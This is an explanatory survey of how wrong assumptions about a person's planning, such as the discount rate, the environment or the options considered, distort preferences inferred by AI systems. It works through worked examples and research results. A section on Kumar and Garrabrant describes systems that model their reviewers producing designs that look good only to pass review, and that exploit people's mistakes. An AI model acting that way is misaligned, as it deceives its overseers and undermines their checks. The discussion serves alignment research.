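*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a reward function is the wrong form for human values. The usual kind of reward function scores each action in each situation and adds up the scores, so it can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what somebody said earlier. It also has to rank every pair of options as better, worse or equally good. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £10 in one country would settle the choice, and for most people it would not.

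*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that preferences result from reasons and a ranking leaves those reasons out. It gives the example of a person who puts career before relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or without full information, but the paper argues that the theory of preferences doesn't determine which conditions to exclude. Economists have to bring in that judgement from outside the theory, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's system needs normative assumptions. The paper instead proposes representing values together with their reasons, in "thick models of value", which it describes as still mostly theoretical.

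The best reply is that a reward function is a compact approximation, and that a richer form makes values harder to infer. Promises fit into a reward function if the description of the situation includes them. A utility function over whole histories can express even more, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself acknowledges that any representation of preferences has to trade expressiveness against structure and ease of computation. For example, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function could assign 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. It would explain the purchases perfectly but give no guidance on what to buy next.

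Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply if values were represented in a different form. If a list of reasons replaced the reward function, for example, a planner that ignores the list could still fit any behaviour. The objection is strongest as advice about what a system should be able to represent. A reward function may be adequate for choosing Omar's route to work, where he is willing to trade time against comfort. For the choice between two countries, a system needs to be able to represent that the options are not comparable, so it can leave the decision to the person.

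## What a wrong model of the person does to inferred preferences

An AI system that infers preferences has to assume some planner, and nobody knows people well enough to specify exactly the right one. Some errors in the planner are harmless, while others lead the system to infer preferences the person has never had.

### An impatient person modelled as patient

On free evenings Maya either watches television, which is worth 2 points to her at once, or practises a piano piece. Practising brings her nothing that evening, but playing the piece well ten weeks later is worth 5 points. Maya discounts steeply, multiplying the value of anything by 0.9 for each week she has to wait, so the 5 points are worth only 1.74 to her now. With the softmax rule and β at 1, she watches television on 56% of evenings.

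Suppose a system observes Maya but assumes a weekly factor of 0.99. A point ten weeks away then keeps 90% of its value, so the system can explain the 56% only if playing well is worth 1.93 points. It infers that Maya likes television slightly more than playing well, when she actually likes playing well two and a half times as much as television. Observing her for longer increases the system's confidence in this wrong estimate.

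A different delay could reveal the mistake. If Maya can learn an easier piece in five weeks, and playing it is also worth 5 points to her, she watches television on 28% of evenings, while the system predicts 54%. But if the system can give each piece its own value, it will value the easier one at 3.1 points and fit her choices perfectly again. It will then have inferred a second preference that Maya doesn't have, for easier pieces.

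### Which errors a system can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the planner are harmless. Let g be the planner a person really uses and f the planner the system assumes. The person's true reward function R produces the policy g(R). With unlimited observations, the system settles on a reward function R′ that explains this policy under its own assumption:

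f(R′) = g(R)

The error is harmless if every such R′ is close enough to R. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means that both reward functions have the same best policies or, by a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard. The softmax rule passes the stricter test when only β is wrong, because doubling β just halves every inferred reward. It passes the looser test for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. Maya is not such a person, because a patient planner with her tastes would mostly practise. Neither assumption tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the environment, but Skalse and Abate expected a small error in either to do only a little damage.

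A year later they tested this expectation with a graded measure. In Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings are about 0.5 apart. The assumed planner f is ε-robust to the true planner g if four conditions hold:

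1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same planner.

The first condition is the guarantee a designer wants. The second excludes planners that would give the right answer only by luck, and the third ensures that the system never observes behaviour its model considers impossible. The last just keeps the word "misspecification" meaningful. For the softmax rule, the results are:

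| What the system gets wrong | Worst effect on the inferred ranking of policies |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | None |
| The discount rate, by any amount | Close to unrelated to the true ranking, or worse |
| How the environment responds to actions, by any amount | Close to unrelated to the true ranking, or worse |
| The observed action probabilities, by any amount | Close to the opposite of the true ranking |

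### A loan that behaviour cannot reveal

A loan illustrates the result for discount rates. Suppose one route through an environment gives a person 990 extra points now and takes away 1,000 points a week later. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth exactly 990 points now, so it cancels the gain. Two people with this discount factor therefore behave identically if their reward functions differ only in whether they include the loan.

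A system that assumes a factor of 0.98 must draw the same conclusion about both. But at 0.98 the loan is worth 10 points, and a large enough loan would outweigh everything else in the reward function, so the system will be badly wrong about at least one of them. Judging the answer at the person's own factor of 0.99 doesn't help, because a different loan, of 980 points now against 1,000 later, is neutral at 0.98 but loses 10 points at 0.99.

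A wrong model of the environment can also distort inferred preferences. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right may go straight right, or diagonally up or down to the right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they lead to the same behaviour, and watching the person doesn't reveal which one is correct. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 point under the first function and loses 1 point under the second.

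These proofs need only one pair of reward functions for which the inference goes wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition describes the worst case and leaves out how likely each reward function is. Few people's preferences contain enormous hidden loans. If the system assumed a factor of 0.91 for Maya, it would put playing well at 4.48 points, close to the true 5. Restricting the definition to a set of plausible reward functions sometimes removes the problem. For example, if only one event in the environment brings any reward, a loan is impossible and a wrong discount rate does no harm. But the true reward function has to be in the set, and somebody has to know that it is.

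The result on action probabilities is less worrying than it looks. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 choices. A wrong guess would leave the person only 0.01 points worse off. It counts as the largest possible error only because the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is.

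Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates covers planners with a constant discount factor. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better.

### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, as with a dimmer switch, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone sets a dimmer to exactly 62%, and the system infers that they like fairly bright light. The person might instead love near-darkness but have a strange attraction to 62% that doesn't extend to nearby settings. This quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour because it affects such a narrow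 range, but it completely changes what this one observation means.

The quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the system happened to observe, which makes the case very unlikely. Hong and colleagues exclude it with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, the log-probability of each action must follow a curve with a single peak, and the curve must bend by at least some amount c. An action that has become less likely then can't become more likely again. Under this condition,

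average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability the assumed policy gives to the person's actions than the true policy does. If researchers reduce the divergence, the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward falls in proportion.

For an impatient person, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The two results rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and they measure error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that there is no unique best fit in most real cases, and that two sets of parameters can be close together yet produce opposite rankings of policies. They also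 note that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

The bound can also be too loose to use. With two actions and a largest reward of 5, the formula caps the divergence in Maya's case at 1,800, but the actual figure is about 0.8. The bound supports the general claim that better models help, but a designer can't use it to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

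Hong and colleagues then tested the claim on simulated biases and on ten people playing a game. They steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the system inferred the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then mixed its policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions to get a range of assumed models. The more closely the assumed model resembled the players, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

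This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each intermediate model was partly correct, whereas a researcher who improves a model in practice may correct one bias and introduce another. The game also set the reward as a single number. Inferring what people want when nobody has assigned them a goal is much harder, and there is no known correct answer to check the result against.

### Options the person never considered

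A system can have the right discount rate and still be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues simulated walkers in a grid with patches of lava. In one test, the walker considers only routes that end at the goal square, and so takes a long route through some lava. The robot's model of the walker wrongly includes a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The robot therefore infers the wrong preferences from the walk, and acting on them loses 0.67 points in an environment where the goal is worth 2.

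Such errors can cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the robot's expected loss is zero if it is as likely to add an option to the person's list as to leave that option out. This assumes that the best option is always among those the person considers, so that the person would choose the same thing from their own list or the robot's. Real errors are probably not balanced, since a system with a complete catalogue will more often add options that people overlooked. Losses were worst when the robot's list included a better option that the person had missed and the person had considered options missing from the robot's list.

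### How a bias can reveal a preference

If an observer knows that Maya is impatient, her impatience can make her preferences easier to infer. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99 and no noise, she would practise whenever playing well was worth more than 2.2 points to her. With a factor of 0.9, she practises only if it is worth more than 5.7. If the observer wants to know whether playing well is worth 3 points or 10, a patient Maya's choice is uninformative because she would practise in both cases. An impatient Maya practises only if it is worth 10, so the observer can infer the value from her choice.

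Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They took the equation a perfect planner uses to value its options and altered one part at a time to produce noise, optimism, short-sightedness and other biases. They measured how much probability an observer who knew the bias would give to the true reward function. In small random environments, every bias except one modelled on prospect theory had at least one setting where this probability was higher than it was for a perfectly rational planner.

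In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all of them, so the observer learned next to nothing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which gave the observer about half of the information it needed. Short-sighted planning is not always more informative, however. If the observer wants to know whether playing the piano is worth 1 point or 3, only the patient version of Maya can reveal the answer. Chan and colleagues also picked the most informative setting of each bias for their main comparison, and real people's biases may not match it.

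When the observer wrongly assumed the softmax rule, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. With 64 possible reward functions, an observer that has seen nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64, but one that misread the behaviour could become confident in a wrong function and give the true one even less. An observer that knew the kind of bias, but not its exact strength, often did better than one that assumed softmax. For example, a system that put Maya's weekly factor at 0.85 would value playing well at 8.9 points, which is too high, but would still rank it above television.

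Chan and colleagues simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's actual one. Their results are therefore good evidence about what an observer could learn from a known bias, but they can't show which biases people have or how well a designer could identify them.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid assuming a particular bias. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce a person's behaviour. Any reward function can fit the behaviour if the planner can be anything, so they assumed that the person plans in the same way in all similar environments. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the person's rewards in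 some of the environments.

They tested the method on 12 simulated people in thousands of small grids. Six made no random errors and six did, and most had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The table gives the average share of the available reward that a planner collected by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Model of the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
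| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the softmax rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the person, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Exact planning method, with no biases | 96% | 48% |

When people's choices had no noise, learning their bias did no better on average than assuming they were optimal. The exact method, which assumed optimality, outperformed every network even though most of these people were biased, because the network's imprecise planning hurt its results more than adapting to the bias helped. When people's choices were noisy, the learned planner was clearly best, especially for people who discounted hyperbolically.

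One version of the network started without any assumption that people are close to optimal. It predicted people's actions in new grids better than all the other versions, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the available reward. This is the same problem as in the example of Nora's tea, because the version that best predicted people's actions had learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

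Shah and colleagues conclude that systems need something between a fixed bias and a completely flexible network. The automated searches of 2025 and 2026 are a natural candidate, because they learn the form of a planner from data but write it as exact code. They also satisfy the assumption that rewards are known, since experimenters set the reward for each choice. Their weak point is the assumption that people plan the same way in other settings. The butterfly and coin tasks were similar but needed different learning models, so a bias learned in the laboratory could be the wrong one to assume about somebody's piano practice.

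### The case for leaving people out of the model

If every model of a person is somewhat wrong, one response is to build AI systems that model people as little as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make a case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, but they worry mainly about accurate models. A model built from people's choices and ratings captures what they approve of when they have limited time and information, which differs from what they want on reflection.

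Their central argument is about checking an AI system's work. Suppose a highly capible system designs a city's transit network, and experts review the design before anyone builds it, using only their own judgement. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system has no model of that judgement, but if it has one and has learned to satisfy it, the design may look good because it suits the reviewers.

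Suppose that half of all designs are good and that 90% of the good ones pass review. If 10% of the bad ones also pass, a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If the system can make bad designs convincing and 60% of them pass, the chance falls to 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep fixing a system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them. The two researchers expect this pressure to be much weaker, however.

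They add several ways in which a model of people could make other failures worse:

- **Programming errors.** If a mistake reverses the sign of a system's goal, a system built to solve puzzles would probably do less harm than one built around what people care about.
- **Manipulation.** A system that can predict which mistakes people make is close to one that can exploit them.
- **Threats.** If a system cares about people's values, an outsider can threaten those values to control it.
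- **Simulated people.** A detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally.
- **Unplanned agents.** A system that predicts goal-directed people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this risk only slightly.

Kumar and Garrabrant also set out the difficulties with their proposal to build systems without human models. People's preferences are the most obvious source of information about which tasks are worth doing, and instructions that leave them out tend to omit something important. A transit network is for people, so its designer has to know how they travel. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. Systems that model people may also perform better than those that don't. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, but they consider practical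 research on systems without human models neglected and ask for more of it. Two later reviewers praised the post for drawing attention to the idea.

The competitive difficulty has proved serious. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained in artificial environments would be less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video, but developers have since built their most capable general systems from human text. These systems already contain a human model, so the practical question is how to limit its use. The argument about reviewers still applies to them, and RLHF strengthens it by training the system directly on people's approval.

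### Where readability helps

A readable model makes misspecification easier to investigate, because a researcher can change a named parameter, such as the discount factor, and repeat the inference. The inferred value of playing well is 5 points with a factor of 0.9, 2.9 with 0.95 and 1.93 with 0.99. Maya therefore prefers television only if her factor is above about 0.986. A system that isn't sure her factor is that high should ask her before it cancels her piano lessons. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and using methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward. However, this check covers only the parameters included in the model. If Maya skips practice because her neighbours complain about the noise, changing the discount factor won't reveal that.

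Readability also helps with the commuter's reversed signs, which no test on behaviour would reveal but anyone who reads the equation can see. Someone does have to read it, though, because automatic checks can miss mistakes. The two-step program that mixed up an option's value with a screen's value passed all of DisCo's automatic checks.

Short programs carry the lowest risks from simulated people and unplanned agents. A learning rule with four parameters is very unlikely to have experiences and is too small to contain a hidden goal. The lower risk comes more from the program's size than from its clarity, and it disappears if a large network has to run alongside the program to supply hypotheses, as in AutoToM.

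Making a model readable does little to prevent manipulation and may make it easier. A clear rule for when a decoy changes people's choices is as useful to a dishonest letting agent as to a researcher, and an extortionist could use a list of somebody's values to decide what to threaten. Limiting what the model covers protects people better, because a program that predicts only which road a commuter takes is of very little use to a manipulator.

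If the part of a system that predicts approval is a separate, readable program, reviewers can see which features raise the predicted approval and check a design on features the program leaves out. But if an LLM produced the design, the LLM also learned a model of people in training, which reviewers can't read, and the design may appeal to them in ways the readable program doesn't describe.
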